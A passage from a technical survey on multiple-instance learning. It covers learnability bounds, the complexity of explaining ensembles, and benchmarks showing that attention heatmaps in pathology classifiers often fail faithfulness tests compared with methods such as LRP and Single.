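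Suppose the rules for instances have VC dimension $d$, and take $m$ bags of at most $r$ instances each. Two rules that label some bag differently must also label some instance differently. So the number of ways to label the bags cannot exceed the number of ways to label the $rm$ instances inside them, which a standard result limits to $(erm/d)^d$. Labelling the bags in all $2^m$ possible ways therefore requires

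$$2^m \le \left(\frac{erm}{d}\right)^d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \le d \log_2\frac{erm}{d}.$$

The largest $m$ that satisfies this grows like $d \log r$. Increasing the bag size from 10 to 1,000 only triples the logarithm. The theorem covers any aggregation rule with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, but it assumes that the learner knows the rule in advance, and investigators often don't.

The result applies only to bags, and Sabato and Tishby give a simple example of why it can't extend to instances in general. Suppose every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Under the standard MIL assumption, all the bags are then positive, so a classifier that always answers "positive" makes no mistakes on bags. But nobody could learn from any amount of such data which instances are positive.

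Doran and Ray identify a condition that rules out this situation. They imagine learning to recognise spoons from photographs labelled only as containing a spoon or not. If spoons and forks only appear together, a learner can't work out from the labels which object is the spoon. Occasional photographs of a fork alone would resolve the ambiguity. In general, they require every negative instance to have probability at least $\gamma$ of appearing in a negative bag, for some $\gamma > 0$.

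Their method copies each bag's label onto its instances. Positive instances then always get the correct label, because they never occur in negative bags. Negative instances get the wrong label at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the time. Since the mistakes go in only one direction, a learner can choose the rule that fits all the negative labels and contradicts as few of the positive ones as possible. The number of examples that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of the order of

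$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The factor $1/\gamma$ can be very large. If 1% of instances are positive and bags contain independent draws, a negative instance in a bag of 100 has a 37% chance that the other 99 are all negative. In a bag of 1,000, the chance is about one in 23,000. The guarantee for instances then requires tens of thousands of times more data than it would with single instances, though the guarantee for bags has barely changed. Pathologists face a version of the fork problem if inflamed tissue appears on nearly every slide that has a tumour and on few that don't.

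Whether a network can learn to label instances depends on its design as well as the data. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, assume that a network can learn to label bags and ask which designs can then also label instances. Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance must not use information from outside that instance.

Attention pooling, the learned weighted sum from Ilse and colleagues, fails this condition because an instance's weight depends on the other instances in the bag, and the network multiplies the instance's vector by that weight before classification. *Conjunctive pooling* satisfies the condition because the network first makes a prediction from each instance's own vector, then uses the weights only to combine the predictions. Jang and Kwon also use the condition to dispute a proof that the patch scores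 of additive MIL, a design for cancer slides, are proportional to Shapley values.

Their experiment on synthetic bags measured how well each design ranks positives above negatives, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network with attention pooling scored 0.95 on bags and 0.73 on instances. TransMIL, which applies attention repeatedly, scored 0.96 on bags but only 0.54 on instances. Conjunctive pooling scored 0.95 on both. These results fit the theory, but additive MIL, which also cannot learn instances according to the theory, scored 0.81 on them. So designs that fail the theory's condition can range from near chance to fairly good on instances.

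Conjunctive pooling removes one obstacle to learning about instances, but the data must still contain enough information. In Sabato and Tishby's example, all bags have the same label, so the data contain nothing to learn from, whatever pooling method is used.

The condition is also hard to meet. Jang and Kwon conclude that a network fails it if its instance vectors come from a recurrent layer, which passes information along a sequence. By the same reasoning, a language model's token vectors would fail it, since attention has already mixed other tokens into them.

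*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a later system for tissue slides, tries to meet Jang and Kwon's condition by training on instances directly. It takes the patches with the most attention, from the top 5% up to the top 20%, gives them the label of the whole slide, and trains the attention network to classify them one at a time. The paper proves that this satisfies the condition. However, the method would not separate a spoon from a fork that always accompanies it, because both could receive high attention and would then get the same label.

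### The cost of computing an explanation

Someone who knows every piece and the aggregation rule has all the information that determines the decision, but extracting an explanation from it may still take too long. Bassan and colleagues study this problem for *ensembles*, classifiers whose pieces are member models that vote. Here, explaining a decision means identifying the inputs it depends on. They compare the work needed to explain one member with that needed to explain the vote.

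Their first type of explanation is a *sufficient reason*: a set of inputs $S$ that settles the decision by itself. If $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the case at hand, then fixing the inputs in $S$ at their actual values must leave the decision unchanged for all possible values $z$ of the rest:

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

One can ask whether a given set of inputs is sufficient, or what the smallest sufficient set is. One can also ask for the *minimum change*, the smallest set of inputs that could reverse the decision if altered. In the document with ten hostile tokens, any one of them is a sufficient reason, so the minimum change must include all ten. Two further questions are what fraction of the possible values for the inputs outside a given set would preserve the decision, and what the Shapley value of an input is.

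Complexity theory sorts such questions by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

- **P** contains questions that a program can answer in a time that grows like a fixed power of the size, such as its square. In this theory they count as easy.
- **NP** contains questions where a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes", although finding that evidence may take very long. For **coNP**, the easily checked evidence supports a "no". One counterexample, for instance, shows that a set of inputs is not sufficient.
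- **$\Sigma_2^P$** contains questions where even checking the evidence for a "yes" can mean solving a coNP problem. To confirm that a small sufficient reason exists, one has to verify that a proposed set really is sufficient.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many inputs lead to a "yes". Researchers believe these are harder still.

A question is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, and *hard* for it if it is at least that difficult. Nobody has a method that solves every case of an NP-complete question quickly, and one exists only if P equals NP, which most researchers doubt. With these terms, the comparison by Bassan and colleagues, which includes some earlier results by others, looks like this:

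| Question | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the minimum change? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| What fraction of completions preserves the decision? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
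| What is the Shapley value of an input? | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs until it reaches a leaf with an answer, and a linear model compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. People often regard both as interpretable. For most of the questions, one such model is easy to explain, but a vote among many is not. The exceptions are the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard to find for a single tree, and the last two questions, which are already hard to answer for a single linear model.

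The proof builds an OR out of a majority vote. It starts with $n$ patterns, each involving a few features, and gives each pattern a member that votes yes when the pattern matches. It then adds $n-1$ members that always vote yes. A majority of these $2n-1$ members is $n$, so the ensemble outputs yes exactly when at least one pattern matches. If the ensemble outputs yes for some input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision only if every possible input matches some pattern. Deciding whether every input does so is coNP-complete, even when each pattern involves only three features. Making the members smaller therefore doesn't help, and Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the aggregation.

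### Two linear models and a few trees

For linear models, two members are enough. The proof uses the *subset-sum problem*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any selection from a given list of positive whole numbers adds up to exactly a target $T$. Each input determines whether one number is included in the selection. The first model outputs yes if the total is below $T$, and the second outputs yes if it is above $T$. A tie counts as a yes, so the ensemble outputs no only when the total is exactly $T$.

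With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, the ensemble outputs "yes" for every selection, including the empty one, except the two that sum to 16 (3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8). Determining whether the "yes" for the empty selection would survive any change of inputs therefore requires determining whether any selection sums to the target. Four numbers give 16 selections to try, and 100 numbers give about $10^{30}$. Finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches its full difficulty, $\Sigma_2^P$, with five linear models.

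This result is less of an obstacle in practice because subset sum is difficult only when the numbers have many digits. If the weights of two linear models are rounded to small whole numbers, a program can go through the inputs one by one and keep a manageable list of every pair of totals the two models could reach. Rounding doesn't remove the difficulty in the OR construction, whose members need only weights of 1, −1 and 0, but that construction requires many members.

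Ensembles of trees are easier to explain when there are few trees. Each input leads to one leaf in each tree, so $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each have at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, which a computer can easily go through, but a hundred such trees have up to $10^{200}$. When the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions are back in P. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when people will need explanations.

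Neural networks show no such gap. A vote among several networks can easily be rewritten as one larger network, so explaining the vote is in the same complexity class as explaining one of its members. Explaining a single network is already hard, so for a system made of neural networks, these theorems do not show that the difficulty comes from combining them.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) also examines the effect of thresholds, in models that pass each input through its own smooth curve and add up the results. For discrete inputs, computing Shapley values is in P when the output is the sum itself, but #P-complete when a final threshold turns the sum into a yes-or-no classification. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still easy for the classifier, so how hard the same system is to explain can depend on the kind of explanation.

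The difficulty of finding an explanation also depends on whether it covers one decision or all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of inputs globally sufficient if it determines the decision in every case. For a linear model, finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is in P, but finding the smallest globally sufficient set is coNP-complete. An input with a tiny weight can change the decision only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total very close to the threshold, and checking whether such a combination exists is again a subset-sum problem.

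The order is reversed for a decision tree, where the global task is in P and the task for a single decision is NP-complete. The only minimal globally sufficient set is the set of inputs that can ever affect the output, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. So even for simple models, how easy it is to explain individual decisions is an unreliable guide to how easy it is to explain the model's overall behaviour.

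### What hardness theorems leave open

All of these theorems are worst-case results, showing that no method is fast on every ensemble (assuming, for the NP-complete questions, that P and NP differ). The proofs use ensembles built to encode difficult puzzles, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. Despite the hardness results, researchers use general-purpose logic solvers to compute exact explanations for tree ensembles. How often those solvers fail on trained models is an empirical question.

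The theorems are also about exact answers, but an approximation may be good enough. One can estimate a piece's Shapley value by adding the pieces in random orders and averaging the effect of adding that piece. If the output is always 0 or 1, then 10,000 random orders give a standard error of at most 0.01, however hard the exact calculation is. That is precise enough to find an input that has a third of the credit. It is less useful when 1,000 inputs share the credit equally, because each value is then 0.001 and the standard error is about 0.0003, nearly a third of the value. Even exact Shapley values would be the same for AND and OR.

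Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability, which concerns how much computation it takes to produce an explanation, from human understanding. A model can have either one without the other. The pair of linear models in the subset-sum proof is easy to understand, because it outputs no when the chosen numbers add up to exactly $T$, but it is hard to compute whether any choice of numbers does so. Conversely, consider a single linear model that takes a majority vote over 10,001 yes-or-no inputs, all of which are yes. A computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason is a list of 5,001 inputs, which is too long for a person to read comfortably.

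## Experiments on synthetic bags where the right answer is known

Doctors can be sure of a slide's diagnosis without knowing which patches justify it, which makes it hard to check whether an explanation is correct. Researchers therefore build synthetic bags in which they know the key instances. For example, they might label a bag positive whenever it contains a handwritten 3, which makes the 3s the key instances. They hide the instance labels from the network and use them to check whether an explanation points to the 3s. *milearn* (2025), a software package for multiple-instance learning, includes synthetic bags for this purpose.

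This kind of answer key records the rule that produced the labels, but a network may predict the labels in some other way. An explanation that accurately describes such a network will score poorly against the key.

### Attention weights against the answer key

Many people read the weights in attention pooling as a measure of each instance's importance. Haab and colleagues tested this reading on bags of 250 instances. In some bags, each instance was a list of four random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Their means were (0, 0, 0, 0) in the irrelevant population, (1, 1, 1, 1) in population 1 and (−1, 1, 1, 1) in population 2. Other bags held images of handwritten digits, where the 3s were population 1, the 9s were population 2 and all other digits were irrelevant. The remaining bags held protein measurements from single breast-tumour cells. The two populations were two types of basal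 cell, which indicate more dangerous tumours, and luminal cells were irrelevant.

Under the standard rule, a bag is positive if it contains population 1. The AND rule requires both populations, and the exclusive-or rule requires exactly one of them. For each combination of data and rule, Haab and colleagues searched through many network configurations, kept the five that were most accurate on held-out bags, and trained each 100 times from different random starting points. They scored attention by the chance that an important instance in a positive bag gets more weight than an unimportant one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

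They called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65. The last three columns of the table show how often scores were that low for explanations from a single network, from the averaged weights of 20 networks with the same configuration, and from the averaged weights of 20 with mixed configurations.

| Data | Rule | Mean score | Bad configurations | Poor, one network | Poor, 20 alike | Poor, 20 mixed |
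|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Standard | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random numbers | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers | Exclusive-or | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Standard | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | Exclusive-or | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | Standard | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
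| Tumour cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | Exclusive-or | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually carried some information about which instances mattered, but often much less than the data allowed. The populations of random numbers overlap, so no method could score 1 on them. But under the standard rule, adding up an instance's four numbers would score 0.92, while attention averaged 0.75. Under the AND rule, adding up the last three would score 0.89, while attention averaged 0.59.

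A network's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of its explanations. With random numbers and the standard rule, every network from the top five configurations classified all the validation bags correctly, yet explanation scores within one configuration differed by as much as 0.74. Accuracy and explanation quality were clearly correlated only for random numbers under the AND and exclusive-or rules (0.50 and 0.65). For digits and tumour cells, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.12. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) has a similar example in which all the models predict the label correctly but differ in how well their attention identifies the key instances.

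A network can classify these bags accurately without useful attention. Under the standard rule, about half the instances in a positive bag are positive. If a network weights all 250 lists of random numbers equally, their average in each of the four places is about 0.5 for a positive bag and about 0 for a negative one. Random variation in each average is only about 0.07, so the network can tell the bags apart almost perfectly from the mean. Haab and colleagues found that the networks whose attention wasn't useful had spread it almost evenly over most instances. These weights correctly describe how the network combines instances, but they don't help identify the positive ones. Attention pooling doesn't require the weights to follow the standard rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which applies the same pooling rules to steps of reasoning, warns that training can settle on degenerate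 solutions for this reason.

Averaging the weights of 20 networks removed most of the poor explanations, but not for the AND rule with random numbers or digits. Haab and colleagues suspect that those networks disagreed too much for an average to help, and suggest trying a majority vote. The averaged weights describe the 20 networks as a group. That may be enough for a biologist looking for dangerous cells, but it doesn't explain a decision that a hospital's single network has already made.

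The marks for AND and exclusive-or also depend on how importance is defined. Haab and colleagues counted populations 1 and 2 as important under both rules because their presence can affect the label. But a positive bag under the AND rule holds about 75 instances of each, so removing any one instance does not change the label. Under exclusive-or, a bag that contains population 1 is positive partly because population 2 is absent, which attention weights cannot show because they apply only to instances in the bag.

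### Instances that support one class and refute another

Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, want explanations to identify both the key instances in a bag and the classes each one supports. In their main synthetic test, each bag contains about 30 images of digits. Bags with 8s but no 9s are class 1, bags with 9s but no 8s are class 2, bags with both are class 3, and all others are class 0. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and refutes classes 0 and 2. Attention weights can't show this, because each instance has a single non-negative weight for all classes.

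The networks accept bags of any size, so an investigator can remove instances without replacing them. Early and colleagues propose three simple methods that use this. *Single* runs each instance through the network as a bag of its own. *One Removed* takes one instance out of the full bag and measures the change in output. *Combined* averages the two results. Single and One Removed can each miss an important instance. In a bag with two 8s and one 9, Single assigns an 8 almost no importance for class 3, because the network classifies a lone 8 as class 1. One Removed assigns it none either, because the other 8 is still in the bag.

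Their more elaborate method, MILLI (Multiple Instance Learning Local Interpretations), tries many *coalitions*, which are subsets of the bag. It records the network's output for class $c$ on each one and fits a linear approximation:

$$g_c(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if instance $i$ is in the coalition and 0 if it isn't, and $k$ is the size of the bag. An instance supports the class if its $\phi_i$ is positive and refutes it if its $\phi_i$ is negative. SHAP and LIME, another explanation method, fit approximations of the same form. They weight each coalition by its size alone, and they mostly sample very large or very small ones.

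MILLI takes the content of the coalitions into account. It first ranks the instances with Single, starting from rank 0. With the settings chosen for the digit bags, an instance of rank $r$ then enters a coalition with probability

$$p(r) = 0.95 - 0.9\left(1 - \frac{r}{k}\right)e^{-0.01r}.$$

In a bag of 30, the top-ranked image enters 5% of the coalitions and the bottom-ranked one about 93%, and the average coalition has 16 images. The fit weights each coalition in proportion to the average $p(r)$ of its members. Early and colleagues suggest that the images that look most important can be left out more often because a decisive image has a large effect that is easy to detect, whereas it takes many samples to establish that a weak one does little.

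They tested the methods on four network designs and three datasets with known key instances. Besides the digit bags, these were photographs of objects cut into segments, and images of colon tissue in which pathologists had labelled many of the cell nuclei. The score rewards a method for ranking supporting instances near the top and penalises it for refuting ones there, with 1 as the best result. These are the scores for the network with attention pooling:

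| Method | Object photographs | Four-class digits | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Combined | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

MILLI did clearly better than the other methods on the digit bags, where an 8 and a 9 together produce a class that neither produces alone. On a network that averages its instance vectors, it scored 0.947, against 0.828 for the best version of LIME or SHAP. In the other two datasets the instances don't interact in this way, and the Single method, which takes much less computation, did slightly better. The best settings also varied. For colon tissue, with 264 patches in the average bag, Early and colleagues chose coalitions of about two patches. A user therefore has to choose settings that suit the way the instances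 interact, but may be using MILLI to find out how they interact.

MILLI's lead on the digit bags also depended on the measure. In another test, Early and colleagues removed instances in order of claimed importance and recorded how fast the network's output fell, compared with removal in random order. MILLI scored 0.186 on the digit bags, and two of the LIME and SHAP variants matched it. They attribute the tie to the removal test weighting the whole ranking equally, while the answer-key score gives more weight to the top.

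Even a perfect mark would leave part of the rule unexplained. In a bag with one 8 and one 9, MILLI gives both images positive scores for class 3, but those scores don't show that class 3 requires both digits.

### Instances whose role depends on the rest of the bag

In the four-class test, an 8 always supports the same classes. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) added a setting where an image's role depends on the other images in its bag. It replaced fixed instance labels with evidence scores of +1 for an instance that supports a class, −1 for one that refutes it, and 0 for one that is irrelevant in that bag. The researchers then tested explanations on three tasks with bags of 30 digit images, training each network 30 times.

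The first task had four classes. In *Pos-Neg*, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}. In *Adjacent Pairs*, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 is evidence for a positive label if the bag also contains a 3 and is irrelevant otherwise.

Hense and colleagues developed a version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) for such networks. LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same, and each instance ends up with a positive or negative share. They compared it with several methods, including *integrated gradients*, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs rise from zero to their actual values. The score averages how well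 a method puts supporting instances at the top and refuting ones at the bottom. For the network with attention pooling, the results were:

| Method | Four-class | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Single | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On TransMIL, the design that applies attention repeatedly, LRP scored highest on all three tasks, with 0.90, 0.92 and 0.81. The comparison leaves out MILLI, which is too slow for the tissue slides Hense and colleagues had in mind but would have been fast enough for bags of 30. All the methods scored lower on Adjacent Pairs than LRP did on the other tasks, but the networks also did worse on Adjacent Pairs. The attention network scored 0.88 there for ranking positive bags above negative ones, compared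 with 1.00 on the four-class task. Some of the methods' lower scores may therefore be due to networks that hadn't fully learned the rule.

Attention weights have a further problem with Adjacent Pairs, however well the network is trained. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) notes that standard attention pooling computes each instance's raw score from that instance alone. The softmax then rescales the scores but keeps their order, so an image that outranks another in one bag outranks it in every bag that contains both. In a bag with the digits 1, 3 and 4, the 4 matters and the 1 doesn't, but the reverse is true in a bag with 1, 2 and 4, so no fixed order of the two images is right for both bags. Single has the same limitation because it evaluates each image without the rest of the bag.

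Two years later, *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) reused two of these tasks and separated the two halves of the score, one for finding supporting instances and one for finding refuting instances. On the four-class task, ordinary attention scored 0.87 for supporting instances but only 0.53 when the two halves were averaged. That implies about 0.19 for refuting instances alone, which is worse than random. This is probably because attention also gives high weights to images that count against a class, so reversing the ranking to find them puts them last.

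Their remedy is to train a second set of attention weights alongside the first. Training pushes the second set towards a different prediction while keeping its raw scores close to those of the first, so it learns which instances count against the label. With both sets, the averaged score rose from 0.53 to 0.90 on the four-class task and from 0.62 to 0.85 on Adjacent Pairs. Part of this gain needs no retraining, since applying Single to the ordinary network gave 0.88 and 0.79. Both sets of weights still score each image separately, so they can fail on two bags like those above.

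### Bags whose instances depend on one another

In the digit bags, the images have no order and neighbouring images are unrelated. In a brain scan, by contrast, a bleed that shows in one slice usually shows in its neighbours too. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, built bags with this property. Each bag has 15 to 45 instances, and each instance has 768 features, only one of which is informative. That feature normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but in three adjacent instances of each positive bag its mean is 2.

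Looking at neighbouring values helps a great deal. A negative bag of 30 instances has about a 50% chance of containing at least one value above 2, so a single high value is weak evidence that the bag is positive. The chance that it contains three adjacent values averaging more than 2 is below 1%.

Harvey and colleagues knew exactly how the bags were generated, so they could calculate the best possible classifier's predictions. Even with 10,000 training bags, networks with mean, maximum or attention pooling fell at least 0.04 short of that classifier in ranking positive bags above negative ones. TransMIL, which can use neighbouring instances, fell at least 0.03 short. A design that smooths information across neighbours came within 0.014. TransMIL nearly matched the best classifier when the team set its parameters by hand, so the design could represent the rule but training didn't find it.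 If a network hasn't learned the rule, an explanation that matches the right answer misdescribes what the network does.

The problem also occurs with real scans. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) used 21,744 head scans in which experts had marked the slices that show bleeding. They compared the attention weights of three designs with a bell curve that was centred on the middle slice of every scan, whatever the images showed. None of the three beat the bell curve at picking out the slices with bleeding. The curve does well because bleeding shows more often in the middle slices, so a method can score above chance by learning where lesions usually are.

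Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, found that the same curve also beat existing methods on chest and abdominal scans. They then added a training penalty that pushes each scan's attention towards a bell shape whose centre and width depend on the images. With this penalty, attention outperformed the fixed curve, and on two of the three datasets it came within 0.03 of a ceiling they estimated by training with the slice labels. A single bell suits one continuous lesion but not several separate ones, so they gave each of TransMIL's eight attention heads its own curve.

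## Tests of explanations for cancer-slide classifiers

Real tissue slides rarely come with an answer key, so tests on them mostly ask whether an explanation matches what the classifier does.

In the four real-tissue datasets that Hense and colleagues used to test xMIL, a slide has about 10,000 patches on average. In most classifiers, an encoder (a network already trained on a large collection of images) turns each patch into a vector. An aggregation model then combines the vectors, and its final layer outputs one prediction for the slide.

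To explain a classifier's prediction, researchers score each patch of the slide and colour it by its score. They use the resulting heatmap to check that the model relies on tumour tissue and not on, for example, differences in staining between hospitals. They also use heatmaps to look for new biomarkers, here meaning visible patterns in the tissue that predict things such as a mutation or a patient's survival. Both uses assume that the heatmap accurately shows what the model relies on.

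### Ways of scoring patches

Attention weights are the most common choice of explanation, because the model computes them anyway. Experiments with known answers have shown that these weights can miss key instances and don't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In pathology, an attention heatmap may therefore highlight healthy tissue that resembles cancer just as it would a tumour.

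Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, raise this problem and propose a different design. In ordinary attention pooling, a classifier $\psi$ receives the weighted sum of all the patch vectors. Additive MIL applies $\psi$ to each weighted vector separately and adds up the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } \psi\Bigl(\sum_k a_k \mathbf{h}_k\Bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k \psi(a_k \mathbf{h}_k)$$

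Each term in the second sum is one patch's contribution to the score for a class. Contributions can be negative, and they add up exactly to the score.

The constraint barely reduced performance in Javed and colleagues' own comparison. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of slides, adding it to attention pooling changed the score from 0.946 to 0.941 for types of lung cancer and from 0.978 to 0.983 for types of kidney cancer. For breast-cancer metastases in lymph nodes, the score rose from 0.750 to 0.846, perhaps because the constraint reduces overfitting. But they give no error bars, and models with newer encoders score almost 1.00 on the same metastasis data, so the gain may be weak evidence about strong models.

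Additive MIL fell further behind ordinary attention pooling where instances interact. On the Pos-Neg digit bags from xMIL, it scored 0.89 against 0.97. On Adjacent Pairs it scored 0.77 against 0.88, probably because a classifier that processes one weighted vector at a time cannot directly detect a neighbouring digit.

Javed and colleagues also compared heatmaps with a pathologist's outlines of the tumour. The model's additive contributions scored 0.42 for picking out tumour patches and its attention weights scored 0.36, where a perfect score is 1. In one healthy slide that the model had classified as malignant, the contributions highlighted germinal centres, which are normal clusters of immune cells in a lymph node. Several other false alarms had the same cause, so a developer would have a specific problem to fix.

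Even exact contributions don't predict how removing a patch will change the output, because the weights depend on the whole bag. Suppose a slide has three patches with equal weights of 1/3, $\psi$ is linear, and the contributions are 1, 0 and 0. Removing a patch that contributes 0 raises the two remaining weights to 1/2, so the total rises from 1 to 1.5.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Hense and colleagues adapted for xMIL, works on an ordinary model without retraining it. When it reaches the attention layer on its way back from the output, it treats the weights as constants. For attention pooling, the relevance of patch $k$ is

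$$R_k = \sum_d \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\, R_d,$$

where $h_{kd}$ is entry $d$ of the patch's vector and $R_d$ is the relevance that has reached entry $d$ of the slide's vector. Take two patches with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and one-entry vectors 1 and −2. The slide's vector is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If its relevance is also 0.4, the patches receive 0.8 and −0.4. Attention gives both patches positive scores, while LRP shows that the second counts against the verdict. Like the additive contributions, these scores ignore how the weights would shift if a patch disappeared.

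### The patch-removal test

Researchers can compare such methods without an answer key by removing patches and watching the output. The largest comparison comes from Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. For each slide and each heatmap, their test goes as follows:

1. Sort the patches by score and divide them into 100 equal groups.
2. Remove the group with the highest scores, run the model on the remaining patches and record its output.
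3. Remove the next group and run the model again, until no patches are left. (For the empty slide, the model receives an array of zeros.)
4. Start again with the full slide and remove the groups in the opposite order, lowest scores first.

If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. Let $X_m$ be the slide after $m$ removals and $f$ the model. The area under each curve is

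$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m),$$

and the heatmap's score, the *symmetric relevance gain*, is the area for lowest-first removal minus the area for highest-first removal.

Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, 1,000 of which show tumour, and the model outputs 1 if any tumour patch is present and 0 otherwise. A perfect heatmap puts all the tumour in the top ten groups. With highest-first removal, the output is 1 for the full slide and after each of the first nine removals, then 0, so the area is 0.10. With lowest-first removal, the output stays at 1 until the last group is removed, so the area is 1.00. The heatmap's score is the difference, 0.90. Random scores would almost certainly leave some tumour in the last group in either order, so both areas would be 1.00 and the score would be zero.

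### Six methods on ten tasks

Hense and colleagues had used a simpler version of the test in 2024, with only highest-first removal and correctly classified slides. The table gives the average area for TransMIL, a transformer; a lower area is better. HPV is a virus that causes some head and neck cancers, and *TP53* is a gene that often mutates in lung cancer.

| Method | Metastases | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | *TP53* mutation |
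|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention weights | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

LRP came first on all four tasks, and did so again with attention pooling. Attention weights did reasonably well at finding metastases but were hardly better than random scores for lung cancer type and HPV.

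The 2026 study kept these four tasks and added six. In two of the new tasks, the model predicts a number, either the activity of the gene *AURKA* in breast cancer or a score for how badly a breast tumour repairs its DNA. The other four concern survival with breast, kidney, brain and bowel cancer. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues combined the ten tasks with two encoders and three aggregation models (attention pooling, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence), giving 60 settings. The models' scores ranged from almost perfect on metastases to between 0.62 and 0.71 on *TP53*.

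In each setting, they compared the four methods in the table, two simple gradient methods and random scores. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They ranked each slide's seven heatmaps from 1 to 7 and averaged the ranks. Single, which runs each patch through the model by itself, had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention weights and the two simple gradient methods ranged from 4.4 to 5.9.

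The gap between these two groups was large in almost every setting and less clear in only two, both on metastases. Attention often performed about as well as random scores. Within the leading group, the differences were usually small and depended on the model. LRP was best for the transformer, and Single was best for attention pooling and Mamba. For example, in a transformer that predicted kidney cancer survival, LRP had an average rank of 1.4 and Single had 2.3.

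Integrated gradients did much better here than in the 2024 table, where it did worse than random scores on *TP53*. The two studies used different encoders and scored the curves differently, so it is hard to say what caused the change. The change suggests that a ranking from one set of models may not hold for another, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues advise developers to run the test on their own model before choosing a method. Their evidence against attention heatmaps is stronger because it held across nearly all the combinations they tried.

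### Do faithful heatmaps match the biology?

A faithful heatmap of a bad model will highlight the wrong tissue, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also ran an independent check. They used four breast-cancer slides with laboratory measurements of gene activity at many points. They cut the slides into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches and trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in each region. They then compared the model's patch scores with the local measurements, which the model had not been given.

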